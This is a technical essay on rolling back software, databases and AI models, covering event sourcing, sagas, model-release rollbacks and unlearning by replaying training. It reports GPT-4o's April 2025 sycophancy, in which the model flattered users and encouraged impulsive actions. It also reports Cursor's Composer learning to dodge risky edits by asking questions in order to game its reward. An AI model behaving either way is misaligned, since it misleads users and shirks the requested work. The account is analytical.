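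Cambria, Ink & Switch's experimental tool, does something similar for JSON documents. A developer writes one two-way translation, called a lens, and people can then edit the same document in old and new versions of a program. Ink & Switch tried this when its task tracker changed from one assigned person per task to several. The old version shows only the first person on the list. If a user of the old version removes that person, Cambria could clear the whole list, which would unassign people the user never saw. Or it could remove only the first person, but then another name would appear in that person's place. Ink & Switch concludes that there is sometimes no perfect option.

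Cambria also can't look up information that a record no longer contains. In an example from the payments company Stripe, an old format includes a whole invoice, with its amount and date, while the new format includes only the invoice's ID. Cambria can fill the gaps with default values, but an old program needs the real amount. The invoice may still exist elsewhere, so a programmer could write code to fetch it using the ID, but no such code could recover where Mary Ann Smith's first name ended.

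These tools have not replaced the manual methods. Deshpande (2026) finds in *Living Databases* that almost no commercial database supports schema changes flexibly and generally. Keeping two schemas synchronised in both directions works only for a limited set of changes, such as adding a column with a default value or deleting one that may be empty. If a new column requires a value and has no default, old programs may be able to read the data but not add to it. Where data cannot be translated between schemas, Deshpande proposes letting old programs use the last snapshot they can read, which will gradually become out of date.

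Ink & Switch's early prototypes converted each edit into every known format as soon as a user made it, but they struggled when a new format was added later. The group switched to storing each edit once, in the format of the program that made it, and translating it only when another program reads it. If a translation turns out to be wrong, the original edit is still there to translate again, as in an event log, which records every change.

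## What can a log of events restore?

Most databases keep only the latest version of each record. When a customer moves house, the new address replaces the old one, and a team that wants the old one back has to look for it in a backup. A program that uses event sourcing saves each change as an event in an append-only log and calculates the current state from those events. Fowler (2005), in *Event Sourcing*, gives the example of a program that tracks ships. An ordinary version stores each ship's current port. An event-sourced version also stores every arrival and departure, so it can calculate where each ship was on any past date.

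The calculation starts from an empty state and applies the events in order:

state after event n = apply(event n, state after event n − 1).

Replaying a million events can be slow, so programs also save snapshots. With a snapshot taken after event 990,000, only 10,000 events remain to replay. Fowler describes a program that loads the previous night's snapshot each morning and, if it crashes, replays only that day's events.

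A team can therefore treat the current state as a copy it can throw away and rebuild, like the contents of McKinley's cache. This works only if every change goes through the log. If an administrator edits a balance directly in the database, the next rebuild will lose the edit.

### A wrong deposit

A bank account is a natural example because, as Fowler points out, its entries are already a log of every change to its balance. Suppose an account holds $100 on Sunday night and the bank then records four events.

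| Day | Event | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Deposit $40 | $140 |
| Tuesday | Deposit $200 | $340 |
| Wednesday | Withdraw $60 | $280 |
| Thursday | Withdraw $150 | $130 |

On Friday the bank discovers that Tuesday's deposit belonged to someone else. Without it, the customer would be $70 overdrawn.

The bank could restore Monday night's snapshot, but that would remove both withdrawals along with the wrong deposit. The account would show $140, although the customer has since taken out $210 in cash.

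Another option is to start from Monday night's snapshot and replay the later events without the deposit. If the log records completed withdrawals, the balance goes from $140 to $80 and then to −$70, which is correct. If it records customers' requests instead, the program will process each request again and may refuse to pay $150 from an account that holds $80. The balance will then stay at $80 even though the customer already has the money.

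The bank could also leave the log as it is and append a correcting entry that subtracts $200. This also gives −$70 and preserves the history. Anyone who later asks why the bank let the customer withdraw $150 on Thursday can see that the account appeared to hold $280 at the time.

Replaying without the deposit and appending a correction give the same balance here because the order of additions and subtractions doesn't affect the total. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, treat this property, commutativity, as a key to understanding corrections. It fails if the bank pays 1% interest on Wednesday night. Let b be what the balance would have been without the wrong deposit. Paying interest and then subtracting $200 gives

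1.01(b + 200) − 200 = 1.01b + 2,

so the customer keeps $2 of interest on someone else's money. The correcting entry should have been for $202. A replay would get the interest right, provided that the log says "pay 1%" and not "pay $2.80".

How an event describes a change also determines whether a program can reverse it. Fowler compares "add $10" with "set the balance to $110". A program can reverse the first by subtracting $10, but it can reverse the second only if it also saved the earlier balance. If it didn't, the team can still go back to a snapshot and replay the log up to the moment before the event. Reversing is faster when the team only needs to undo the last few events in a long log.

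### What replay requires

A replay runs old events through the program's code, so its results depend on the version of the code used. If a bug made the program calculate fees wrongly, the team can fix the bug and replay the events to correct the stored balances. In other cases, the old rules must still apply to old events. If a fee was $10 before November 18 and $15 afterwards, the program has to keep both rules and choose between them by the date of each event.

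Replay also needs the answers that the program originally received from outside. In Fowler's example, a program that looks up an exchange rate on December 5 and replays the event on December 20 needs the December 5 rate. If the outside service can't supply past rates, the program has to save each answer when it arrives and use it during replay.

Research on crash recovery has the same requirement. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) describes methods that assume a program behaves predictably except when it receives an unpredictable input, such as a message or an interrupt. If the system logs all of these inputs and replays them in the original order, the program will return to its state before the crash. A system that logs messages but not interrupts can't reproduce a run that an interrupt affected. Replaying a model's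 training run has similar requirements. Nakajima (2026), in *The Log is the Agent*, meets them for AI agents by logging every model response, since a model may answer the same prompt differently the next time.

Finally, a replay must not repeat effects outside the system. If the original events sent payments, replaying them could send the payments again, and the receiving bank couldn't tell the repeats from new payments. Fowler solves this by passing all outside communication through a gateway, software that sends messages normally but holds them back during a replay.

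This is harder when the purpose of the replay is to correct a bug. Suppose the program charged customers $10 when it should have charged $15. If the gateway sends nothing during the replay, the customers remain undercharged, but if it sends the corrected charge, they will have paid $25 in total. The gateway has to compare what the program did with what it should have done and correct the difference, in this case by charging another $5. A company can avoid some of this by sending bills only at the end of the month, because it can recalculate them as often as it likes before then.

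### Old events in new formats

An event log may contain events in every format its program has ever used, and a full replay has to read all of them. Researchers interviewed 25 engineers about this and other problems with event sourcing, and discussed 19 of their systems in detail. Among the logs whose size the engineers gave as a number of events, the largest held 1.1 billion and grew by 77 million a month. Ten engineers mentioned that rebuilding state from the log was slow, and one scheduled it for weekends.

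The engineers had used five methods to deal with changes of format.

| Method | Engineers | Main benefit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the program tolerate missing or extra fields | 11 | Simple | Can't handle larger changes |
| Add a new type of event and keep code for the old one | 2 | Simple | Clutters the program |
| Translate old events whenever the program reads them | 12 | Leaves stored events unchanged | Translators accumulate and slow down loading |
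| Write a converted copy of the log | 14 | Allows almost any change | Slow for large logs |
| Edit the stored events | 5 | Quick, and leaves a single format | A mistake can destroy data |

Almost all the engineers had used more than one method. Some translated events as they read them until there were too many translators, then wrote a converted copy of the log and started afresh. The researchers recommend starting with the two simplest methods, adding translators when those are no longer enough, and copying the log only when speed or maintenance becomes a problem. They recommend editing events only in systems that don't need an audit trail.

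Append-only was a policy that teams could relax. Eight of the 19 systems never changed an event. Three changed events but kept permanent backups of the originals, and eight changed them without keeping backups permanently. One team compressed and encoded events before storage to make editing difficult, because an engineer was worried that colleagues would change them. In a system that allows edits, a replay reproduces the most recently edited version of the history.

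None of the systems had gone back to storing only current state, but this is weak evidence that event sourcing suits most teams, because the engineers volunteered, many through online groups for people who use the method. Most also said they wouldn't use it for every system.

### Deleting from a permanent log

Privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation can require a company to delete a person's data on request. A log that keeps everything forever conflicts with this duty. Two of the systems in the interviews removed or anonymised personal information, which meant rewriting old events.

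A third system, which managed people's identities, kept personal information in a separate store. Its events referred to a person without containing the details, which the program added when it read the events. If the details had been deleted, the program filled in default values. The log stayed intact, but a replay could no longer restore everything. For example, a bank could still recalculate a balance without the customer's name, but if it had used her date of birth to set her fee, a default date might produce a different balance.

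Another method, crypto-shredding, encrypts each person's data with a separate key and deletes the key when that person asks for their data to be erased. The unreadable data can stay in the log. arc42's *event sourcing* recommends a drill to confirm that nobody can recover the data from the log, its snapshots or anything calculated from them. Old backups need the same check, since restoring a deleted key from one would make the data readable again.

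### Messages that have already left

When several programs exchange messages, returning one to an earlier state can force others to go back too. Suppose program A sends a message to program B, crashes, and restarts from a snapshot taken before it sent the message. B has then received a message that A has no record of sending. To make their records agree, B must also return to a snapshot from before the message, and so must any program that B has sent messages to since. Elnozahy and colleagues call this rollback propagation. In the worst case, known as the domino effect, every program goes back to the beginning despite the saved snapshots. Systems can prevent this by coordinating when their programs take snapshots, or by logging messages so that A can replay them to get back to the point where it sent the message to B.

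Such a rollback can't include people or physical devices. A printer can't take ink off a page, and a cash machine can't retrieve money from a customer who has left. Elnozahy and colleagues call this the output commit problem. Before a system releases any output, it must be able to recover the state that produced it, whatever fails afterwards. In practice, a cash machine saves a snapshot or the necessary log entries before dispensing cash. Otherwise it might pay out $150, crash, and restart with no record of the payment.

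Saving the log first makes every output wait for storage. Some systems pause at each logged event, which keeps recovery simple. Others write the log in the background and run faster, but a crash may destroy entries that other programs have already relied on, which complicates recovery. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces duplicate payments by restored AI agents to the same problem.

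These precautions keep a system consistent with the outputs it has already sent to the outside world, but they don't help if those outputs were wrong. If the bank's machine paid out $150 because of Tuesday's mistaken deposit, a perfect recovery would restore the record of the payment and leave the customer $70 overdrawn.

### Compensating actions

When a company can't erase an effect, it can take a compensating action, such as refunding a charge. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, worked out how a database could organise such actions while they were trying to solve a different problem, the delays caused by long transactions. A transaction is a group of related changes that a database makes either completely or not at all. To guarantee this, the database usually locks the records involved until the transaction ends, so a transaction that takes hours can hold up everyone else.

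Their solution is to split a long transaction into short ones, T1 to Tn, and give each a compensating transaction, C1, C2 and so on. They call the whole sequence a saga. The database guarantees that it will run either

T1, T2, …, Tn

or, if it has to stop after step j,

T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1.

Suppose a customer wants seats on five flights and the process fails after three bookings. The database cancels the third booking, then the second, then the first. Meanwhile, other customers can book seats on the same flights without waiting.

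A compensating transaction has to preserve changes made after the one it undoes. Suppose a flight had 80 reservations, a customer's booking made it 81, and two more people then booked, making 83. Cancelling her seat should leave 82, but restoring the old value would leave 80 and omit the two later bookings. Garcia-Molina and Salem therefore have the compensating transaction subtract one from the current count. The bank's correcting entry preserved the later withdrawals in the same way.

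The drawback of a saga is that other people can see and act on its intermediate results. A traveller might find a flight full and book elsewhere an hour before a cancellation frees a seat. Korth and colleagues give the example of a customer who returns something she bought. The shop can refund her, but the sale may already have prompted it to order more stock and add her to a mailing list. The shop has to use company policy, rather than a log, to decide whether to cancel the order and whether to give her cash or store credit.

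Sagas also depend on old code. A database can undo an unfinished conventional transaction from its own log, even if the program that started it is gone, but to cancel a partly completed saga it needs the compensating code that cancels each completed step. If a team deploys a new version of its software while sagas are in progress, it must keep the old compensating code until they finish. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest having the saga's first transaction store in the database all the code that later steps might need.

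### An undoable e-mail store

Suppose an administrator misconfigures a spam filter and the mail server discards legitimate messages for a day. Restoring the previous day's backup would bring back the old settings but lose all the mail that has arrived since. Brown and Patterson built an e-mail store that avoids this loss (*Undo for Operators*, 2003). It works in three steps, which they call rewind, repair and replay. The system first restores a snapshot of everything on the server, including the operating system. The administrator then fixes the filter, or even replaces the mail software. Finally, the system sends the repaired server all the requests made since the snapshot.

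It can do this because a separate program, the proxy, sits between the users and the mail server. The proxy logs 13 kinds of request, such as delivering, fetching or copying a message, and records what the user asked for rather than what the server did in response. Rerunning a bank's customer requests risked refusing a withdrawal that had already happened. With the mail server, a different outcome is the goal, because the repaired filter should now keep the messages that the faulty one threw away.

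Mail servers often identify a message by its position in a folder, so replaying "delete message 12" on a repaired server might remove the wrong message. Brown and Patterson therefore gave every message and folder a permanent identifier and used those identifiers in the log.

The repair may also contradict what users have already seen. When someone reads a message, the system stores a short code calculated from its contents, and during replay it checks whether the code still matches. If a message has changed or disappeared, the system puts a note in the user's mailbox with an apology and an explanation. It doesn't send notes about new messages. If a user deleted a message after reading it and the repair changes its contents, the system can cancel the deletion and tell the user, who may want to keep the new version.

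Senders need different treatment because a server that wrongly rejects a message normally tells them that delivery has failed. Brown and Patterson's system immediately sends a provisional notice saying that it will keep trying, and delays the final failure notice, typically for four hours. If the administrator repairs the server within that time, the replay delivers the message. After the final notice is sent, a replay won't deliver the message, because the sender may already have acted on the notice.

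Brown and Patterson tested the system with a simulated load of 10,000 users at the busiest time of day. The system added a delay that ranged from 62 milliseconds for a mail delivery session with no content to 484 milliseconds for a typical session of reading mail. Excluding useless data that a bug had written, they estimated that the log took up 0.45 GB per 1,000 users per day. A 120 GB disk could therefore hold about three weeks of requests for all 10,000 users.

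Rewinding took 590 seconds. The storage device's own restore function took only 8 seconds, but it destroyed all later snapshots, so an administrator who rewound too far couldn't have undone it. Replay ran at about 8.8 requests per second, while the requests had originally arrived at up to 6.7 per second. At those rates, half an hour of requests takes about 23 minutes to replay. If the system also had to process new requests arriving at the same rate, it would gain only 2.1 requests per second and need about an hour and a half to catch up. Most of the replay time was spent opening and closing a separate connection for each request, which Brown and Patterson thought they could improve. During a rewind and replay, users could read their mail but not change anything, and incoming messages waited in a queue.

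These tests measured the system's speed, not whether it helped administrators. Brown, Chung and colleagues (2004) later tested the system with human participants and found that it made the mail service more dependable, although some of its behaviour needed improvement.

E-mail is an easy case for this kind of undo because messages often arrive late or out of order anyway, and users are used to filters that replace a suspicious message with an explanation. Brown and Patterson also dealt only with mail arriving at their own server, and decided against trying to "unsend" messages that had already reached other people's servers.

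## Does putting the old weights back reverse a bad model release?

A checkpoint is easier to restore than a database because using a model doesn't change its weights. A company that wants its old model back still has the original file, so it doesn't need a reverse migration script.

Blue-green deployment, canary releases and feature flags also work for model weights. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) also describes shadow deployment, in which a new model processes real requests and engineers log its answers without showing them to users. No user is exposed to a fault, but engineers can't learn how people would react to the answers.

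An old checkpoint can usually process text its successor wrote. McKinley's first script crashed on a stored letter because it required a number, but a language model accepts any text, so an older version can continue a conversation that a newer one began.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. The update flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

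OpenAI began releasing the new version of GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. It monitored usage and feedback for the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old version back first. On Tuesday, OpenAI was still restoring it for paying subscribers, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025).

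A day is much longer than it takes to switch a router or turn off a flag. OpenAI explains that it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. The prompt change was a partial remedy in the meantime.

The rollback removed the sycophancy that the April update had added to ChatGPT, but left what was there before. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the restored March version had problems with sycophancy of its own. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that OpenAI's leaders had already received puzzling e-mails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

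### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI trains its updates with several reward signals, which score the model's answers in different ways. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

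Before the release, the new model generally did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which score a model on prepared sets of questions, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy. Some of the staff who try out each model by hand felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and released it.

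The A/B test was in effect a canary release. A larger test wouldn't have helped, because the fault was common and OpenAI measured it as an improvement.

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The Decoder reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. It also reports that management approved the release because people with the new version returned to ChatGPT more often.

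OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. In September 2026 it decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to CBS News (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). A company that holds a model back gives up a launch, but no users get bad advice from that model.

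### What the old weights could not reach

Restoring GPT-4o's old weights changed only the answers ChatGPT gave afterward. If someone had quit a job on Saturday because ChatGPT praised the idea, Monday's rollback would have come too late to prevent it.

The weekend's conversations also remained in users' chat histories. If a user reopened one, the restored model would process the flattering replies as its own earlier answers and might well continue in the same tone. Starting a new conversation would avoid this problem. OpenAI doesn't discuss it in either of its two accounts of the incident.

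Starting a new conversation might not avoid the effects of ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI had seen stored memories make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that they generally did. Memories that ChatGPT saved during those days would outlast the rollback unless somebody deleted them, as would the thumbs-up ratings that people gave to flattering answers. Training a later model on those ratings could bring some of the flattery back.

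### The whole configuration

OpenAI had changed the system prompt on Sunday to curb the new model's behavior. If it kept that prompt when it restored the old weights, ChatGPT then ran a combination of prompt and weights that OpenAI had not released before.

Alenezi's paper gives a general way to describe this problem. It defines a system's configuration as

c = (k, d, f, θ, p, e),

where k is the code, d is a snapshot of the data, f is the set of rules for turning raw data into the model's inputs, θ is the weights, p is the prompt and the instructions that coordinate the model's work, and e is the environment in which everything runs. The system's behaviour depends on all of c.

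Suppose a release changes all six parts from version 1 to version 2, and the team later restores only the weights. The system is now running

(k₂, d₂, f₂, θ₁, p₂, e₂),

which the team may never have tested. Two versions of six parts can be combined in 2⁶ = 64 ways, and the team has used only two of them. Alenezi therefore argues that a team should roll back the whole configuration and keep a record of everything each deployed model depends on. A search index built from one model's embeddings, for example, may have to go back along with that model.

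The paper is conceptual and gives no figures on how often a partial rollback fails. The configuration it describes covers mainly what developers make and version. It has no separate category for the notes an agent writes while it runs, and restoring an old snapshot of those notes would erase newer ones.

Restoring the old weights would not have fixed Anthropic's problems with Claude Code in the spring of 2026, because the weights were unaffected, as InfoQ (2026) reported. Anthropic had added a word limit to the system prompt on the same day it introduced a new model, Opus 4.7, so a user could easily have blamed the model. Switching back to Opus 4.6 would not have removed the limit, and Anthropic found that the limit lowered both models' scores equally. It identified the harmful line by removing lines from the prompt and testing what changed. It now runs a broad set of tests on each model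 for every change to Claude Code's prompt, and has told its developers to apply model-specific instructions only to the model they are meant for.

### Faults in the serving software

The serving faults of 2025 were harder to trace. Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chips, and the faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. The routing error began on August 5 and at first affected only 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. Users whose requests went to the wrong server were likely to be sent there again, so some had a much worse experience than average. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. The overlapping faults looked like random variation. When complaints rose on August 29, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's routine change to how it spread requests among servers.

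Anthropic had used canary groups and standard tests, but they didn't reveal the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and a test that checks only the final result can miss that mistake. The company later developed more sensitive tests and planned to run them continuously on the systems that serve users.

The compiler fault's history began in December 2024, when engineers noticed that the software for one type of chip occasionally dropped the most likely next word, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround. This exposed a second fault, in a fast method for finding the most likely words. The old version had worked partly because the workaround happened to hide that fault, much as Knight's old trading code had seemed safe only because no orders were using its flag.

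Rolling back was still a good choice in this case, and Anthropic could do it before it fully understood the problem. The fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations had run earlier and whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic also rolled back the change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers had been unable to reproduce the fault there.

### Choosing a known-good configuration

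Current advice for building agents follows the same reasoning. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* recommends keeping every version of an agent's system prompt, reasoning instructions, tool permissions and limits on what it may decide. It also warns against treating a prompt change as low-risk just because no code has changed.

A team should label one configuration as its known-good version. The previous version is a poor default, because it may have been live for only an hour. AWS recommends starting each new version on 5–10% of traffic and automating the rollback so that it takes less than five minutes. It also recommends practising the rollback every three months, because a procedure written six months ago and never run may not work.

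The five-minute target applies to instructions and permissions, so the fair comparison is with OpenAI's Sunday-night prompt change, not its day-long return to the old weights. AWS's list doesn't mention the model itself. A team that rents a model from another company should record exactly which version it uses, but can return to that version only while the provider still offers it.

AWS also suggests triggering a rollback automatically when a quality measurement crosses a threshold. That would probably not have triggered a rollback of GPT-4o, whose measurements had looked good. Microsoft's automatic rollback had a related weakness, since it saved a faulty configuration as "last known good" after the usual checks had passed.

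A known-good version can also stop being good. Alenezi points out that a configuration may pass every test and later fall below the same standard because its input data has changed, even if nobody has changed the configuration. A team that hasn't tested its known-good version for a year therefore doesn't know whether it still works.

### Negative flips

Going back can also take away improvements. When a company updates a model, the new version may answer more questions correctly overall but get some wrong that the old version got right. These cases are called negative flips. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measure them as

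negative flip rate = P(new answer is wrong | old answer was right).

In one example, the model Qwen 2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while its successor, Qwen 3, chose the howler monkey. In another, a teacher gives 5 classes each weekday and 8 on Saturday, and each class has 15 students who each pay $15. The old model correctly calculated $7,425 a week. The new model answered $2,925, which is the income from 13 classes, so it apparently counted 5 weekday classes in total instead of 25.

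Sheng and Lu studied five main updates, all to fairly small models whose weights are public. On a multiple-choice test of 3,000 questions, Qwen 2.5 answered 1,245 correctly. Qwen 3 got 365 of those wrong, a negative flip rate of 29%. Its overall score still rose by 2.1 percentage points, so it must have correctly answered about 430 questions that Qwen 2.5 had missed. A company that went back to Qwen 2.5 to recover the 365 lost answers would lose those gains.

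Rates varied widely. On a test of school mathematics, the same update lost only 31 of 1,196 correct answers, or 2.6%. An update to another model, Mistral, lost 55% of the old model's correct answers on a harder mathematics test. The multiple-choice rates probably exaggerate how much ability an update destroys, because some of the old model's correct answers were presumably lucky guesses. The models had to answer without working through the question and got fewer than half right. Negative flips on these questions were also concentrated where the old model was least confident.

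If a company could predict negative flips, it could keep the new model and send only the risky requests to the old one. Sheng and Lu tested several possible warning signs, including the new model's confidence in its answer and how much more probability the new model assigned to that answer than the old model did. They scored each sign by how often it ranked a random negative flip as riskier than a random other case, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect sign would score 1.

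On the 3,000-question test, the new model's confidence scored between 0.82 and 0.85, counting only questions the old model had answered correctly. A company usually doesn't know which questions those are, and over all the questions the score fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Signs based on comparing the two models helped more often with code and harder mathematics, but none was best for every task and update. Combining them rarely did better than using the best one alone.

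Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model. The table shows the results for signs based on comparing the two models. The number of correct answers lost can be calculated from the flips repaired and the net change.

| Update | Test | Negative flips repaired | Correct answers lost | Net change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | School mathematics | 12 of 45 | about 16 | −0.3 points |
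| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Short programs | 8 of 26 | about 8 | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | Short programs, another set | 5 of 17 | about 2 | +1.8 points |

Choosing 10% of requests at random would repair about 10% of the flips, so the signs carried some information. But the old model usually did as much harm as good, because the new model would have answered many of its requests correctly. The only clear gain rests on five repaired programs in a set of 164, and Sheng and Lu chose the sign for each test after seeing how the signs had performed. A company would also have to pay to run the old model on every request to make the comparison.

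Using the new model's confidence takes less compute but is no more reliable. It repaired 40% of the flips in school mathematics and none in the Gemma test. The study covered only models with 7 to 9 billion weights and turned off reasoning where a model offered it, so these results may not hold for larger models that reason before answering.

### When weights change several times a day

A team that releases a model every few months can designate a known-good version fairly easily. Cursor releases some of its models much more often. One is Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a Tab checkpoint and collect the data for the next training step.

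The speed is part of the training method. Cursor gives Tab a reward when a user accepts a suggestion and a penalty when the user rejects it. In a simplified version, the reward is 0.75 and the penalty is 0.25. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so Tab learns to make a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The calculation that updates the weights assumes that the suggestions came from the model now in training. Once the weights have changed, Cursor needs suggestions from the new version, so it releases that version and watches what users do.

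At one release every five hours, Composer could go through more than 30 checkpoints in a week, each in use for only a few hours. Rare faults are less of a problem than they would be in a small canary, because Tab alone handles about 33 million requests in two hours, and a fault that affects 1 in 100,000 of them would occur about 330 times. Faults that people notice slowly are a bigger problem. OpenAI watched GPT-4o for two days before it was sure of the fault. In that time, a company with a five-hour cycle could release nine more checkpoints, all possibly with the same fault.

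A gradual decline is even harder to date. Suppose each checkpoint is 1% worse than the one before, and the team accepts any checkpoint that is no more than 2% worse than its predecessor. Every release will pass. After 34 releases, about a week, quality will have fallen to

0.99³⁴ ≈ 0.71

of its original level. The team would catch this much sooner if it compared each checkpoint with a fixed version as well as with the previous one.

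Composer had a gradual fault of this kind. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written, it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question. It began to edit code in a smaller share of interactions. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. An older checkpoint would have edited more at first, but it would probably have learned the same habit again if Cursor had kept training it with the old reward. For a model that is still in training, the known-good configuration has to include the rules for training it.

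A team with such a short cycle could keep one checkpoint from each week running for a small share of users. The checkpoint would get a longer trial and serve as a fixed standard for judging later ones. But those users would get an older model, and their reactions would be less useful for training the current one. A full rollback would create the same mismatch between the data and the model being trained, because the data collected since the restored checkpoint would come from other versions.

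The further back a team has to roll a model, the more improvements it loses. Cursor's September 2025 version of Tab made 21% fewer suggestions than the model it replaced, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If a fault had entered early in that training, restoring a checkpoint from before the fault would also have discarded the improvements that came after it.

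## Can one training update be removed from a model while later ones are kept?

If a programmer finds that a code change from three weeks ago was harmful, a version control tool such as Git can often reverse it and leave the later changes in place. If later changes affect the same lines, the tool reports a conflict and the programmer resolves it by hand. A developer who discovers that one batch of training data caused a model to behave badly would like to reverse only the updates from that batch, because returning to the checkpoint from before it would also discard everything the model has learned since. But a training step usually adjusts a great many weights at once, so later updates change the same weights, and no tool reports where they conflict.

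### A model with one weight

Suppose a model has a single weight, w, which starts at 0. Each training step moves w halfway to a target t:

new w = w + 0.5(t − w).

The developer first trains toward 10, which moves w from 0 to 5, and then toward 4, which moves w to 4.5. Later the developer decides that the step toward 10 was a mistake.

According to the training log, that step added 5. Subtracting 5 from 4.5 gives −0.5, but a model trained only toward 4 would have reached 2. The subtraction leaves w further from 4 than it was before any training.

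The step toward 4 depended on where the step toward 10 had left the weight. Starting from 5, it moved w down by 0.5, but starting from 0, it would have moved w up by 2. In the bank account example, a correcting entry worked because the later withdrawals were fixed amounts. A training step is more like an interest payment, which the bank calculates from the current balance.

In this small model, the developer could calculate the correction. The step toward 4 halved the effect of the earlier step, so the amount to subtract is 2.5. A language model has no such simple factor, because its billions of weights affect one another's adjustments. The reliable way to find out where the weights would have ended up without the earlier step is to run the later steps again.

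### Repeating the training without the unwanted examples

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a training system that can remove an earlier update exactly while keeping later ones. The system returns to a checkpoint from before the first unwanted example, then repeats every later step from a log, leaving out the unwanted examples. An event-sourced program rebuilds its state from a log in a similar way.

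Training software processes examples in small groups called microbatches. For each microbatch, the system writes a 32-byte record of the seed for any random choices, the learning rate (which controls how far the weights move), the training step number, the microbatch's size, and whether it is the last in its step. The record also includes two error-detecting codes. A separate file lists the examples in the order the model saw them. Together, the records and the list take up about 4 MB for the largest model tested, compared with 11 GB for one of its checkpoints.

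The developer has to prepare for replay before training begins. A suitable checkpoint must exist and include the optimizer state, mainly running averages of recent adjustments that the training software uses to calculate the next one. Two models with the same weights but different averages would diverge as soon as training resumed. The software versions, type of chip and number format must also stay the same. The system resets its random number generators before every microbatch so leaving out an example doesn't alter the random choices for later ones.

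Leaving out an example can affect how the model trains on the others. If the system removed the example's slot, every later example would move up and might land in a different microbatch, so the system fills the slot with dummy text that adds nothing to the error. It also sums the errors on the examples in a step instead of averaging them. With an average over four examples, removing one would change the divisor from 4 to 3 and give each of the other three a third more weight.

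Abdullah X tested the system on Pythia 2.8B, an open model, by training it further on 20,256 pieces of text and then replaying the run without 1,013 of them. All 2,775,208,960 weights were bit-for-bit identical to those from a reference run that still had the unwanted texts on disk but ignored them. The optimizer state matched too. The same happened with Llama 3.2 1B after the system removed 400 of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. The replay and the reference run shared most of their code, so a bug in that code could have affected both equally.

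On a smaller model, Abdullah X also tried removing the unwanted examples without leaving dummies in their place, and got different weights every time. Those weights aren't wrong, because "the model as it would have been without this data" can mean either the same run with dummies in place of the data or a new run on the remaining data. The developer has to decide which to reproduce.

Exact removal may also change the model's behaviour very little. When Abdullah X tested the Llama model on the 400 removed questions, it scored almost the same before and after removal. Abdullah X draws no conclusion from this, because the paper has no scores from before the model was trained on those questions.

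All these tests started from models that others had already trained and ran on a single GPU, the type of chip usually used to train AI models. The Pythia 2.8B run took 53 minutes.

### The cost of replay

Replay takes the least compute when the unwanted examples all came late in training. In one such test on the smaller Pythia model, those examples made up 1% of the data, and the system had to repeat only 41% of the training steps.

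Scattered examples cost much more. Suppose k unwanted examples fall at random positions in a run. They divide the run into k + 1 stretches, counting the one before the first unwanted example and the one after the last. No stretch is more likely to be long than any other, so each has an expected length of 1/(k + 1) of the run. The system can keep only the stretch before the first unwanted example and has to replay the rest. The expected share to replay is therefore

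1 − 1/(k + 1) = k/(k + 1).

Removing a single example means replaying half the run on average, while removing 9 means replaying 90% and removing 99 means replaying 99%. These figures assume that a checkpoint exists immediately before the first unwanted example. If the developer saves one only every few hundred steps, the replay has to start even earlier. In the Pythia 2.8B test, the first unwanted text appeared almost immediately, so the system started from the beginning and took 52 minutes, hardly less than the original run.

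The system has to replay more of the run if training goes through the data several times. In a run with five passes, even a single unwanted example first appears during the first pass, so removing it means replaying about 90% of the run on average.

A developer who wants to remove one stage of training, such as last Tuesday's update, can expect to repeat all the training that came after it. If the unwanted data is a few hundred web pages scattered through a model's original training, this takes about as much computation as training the model again.

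### Replay on many chips

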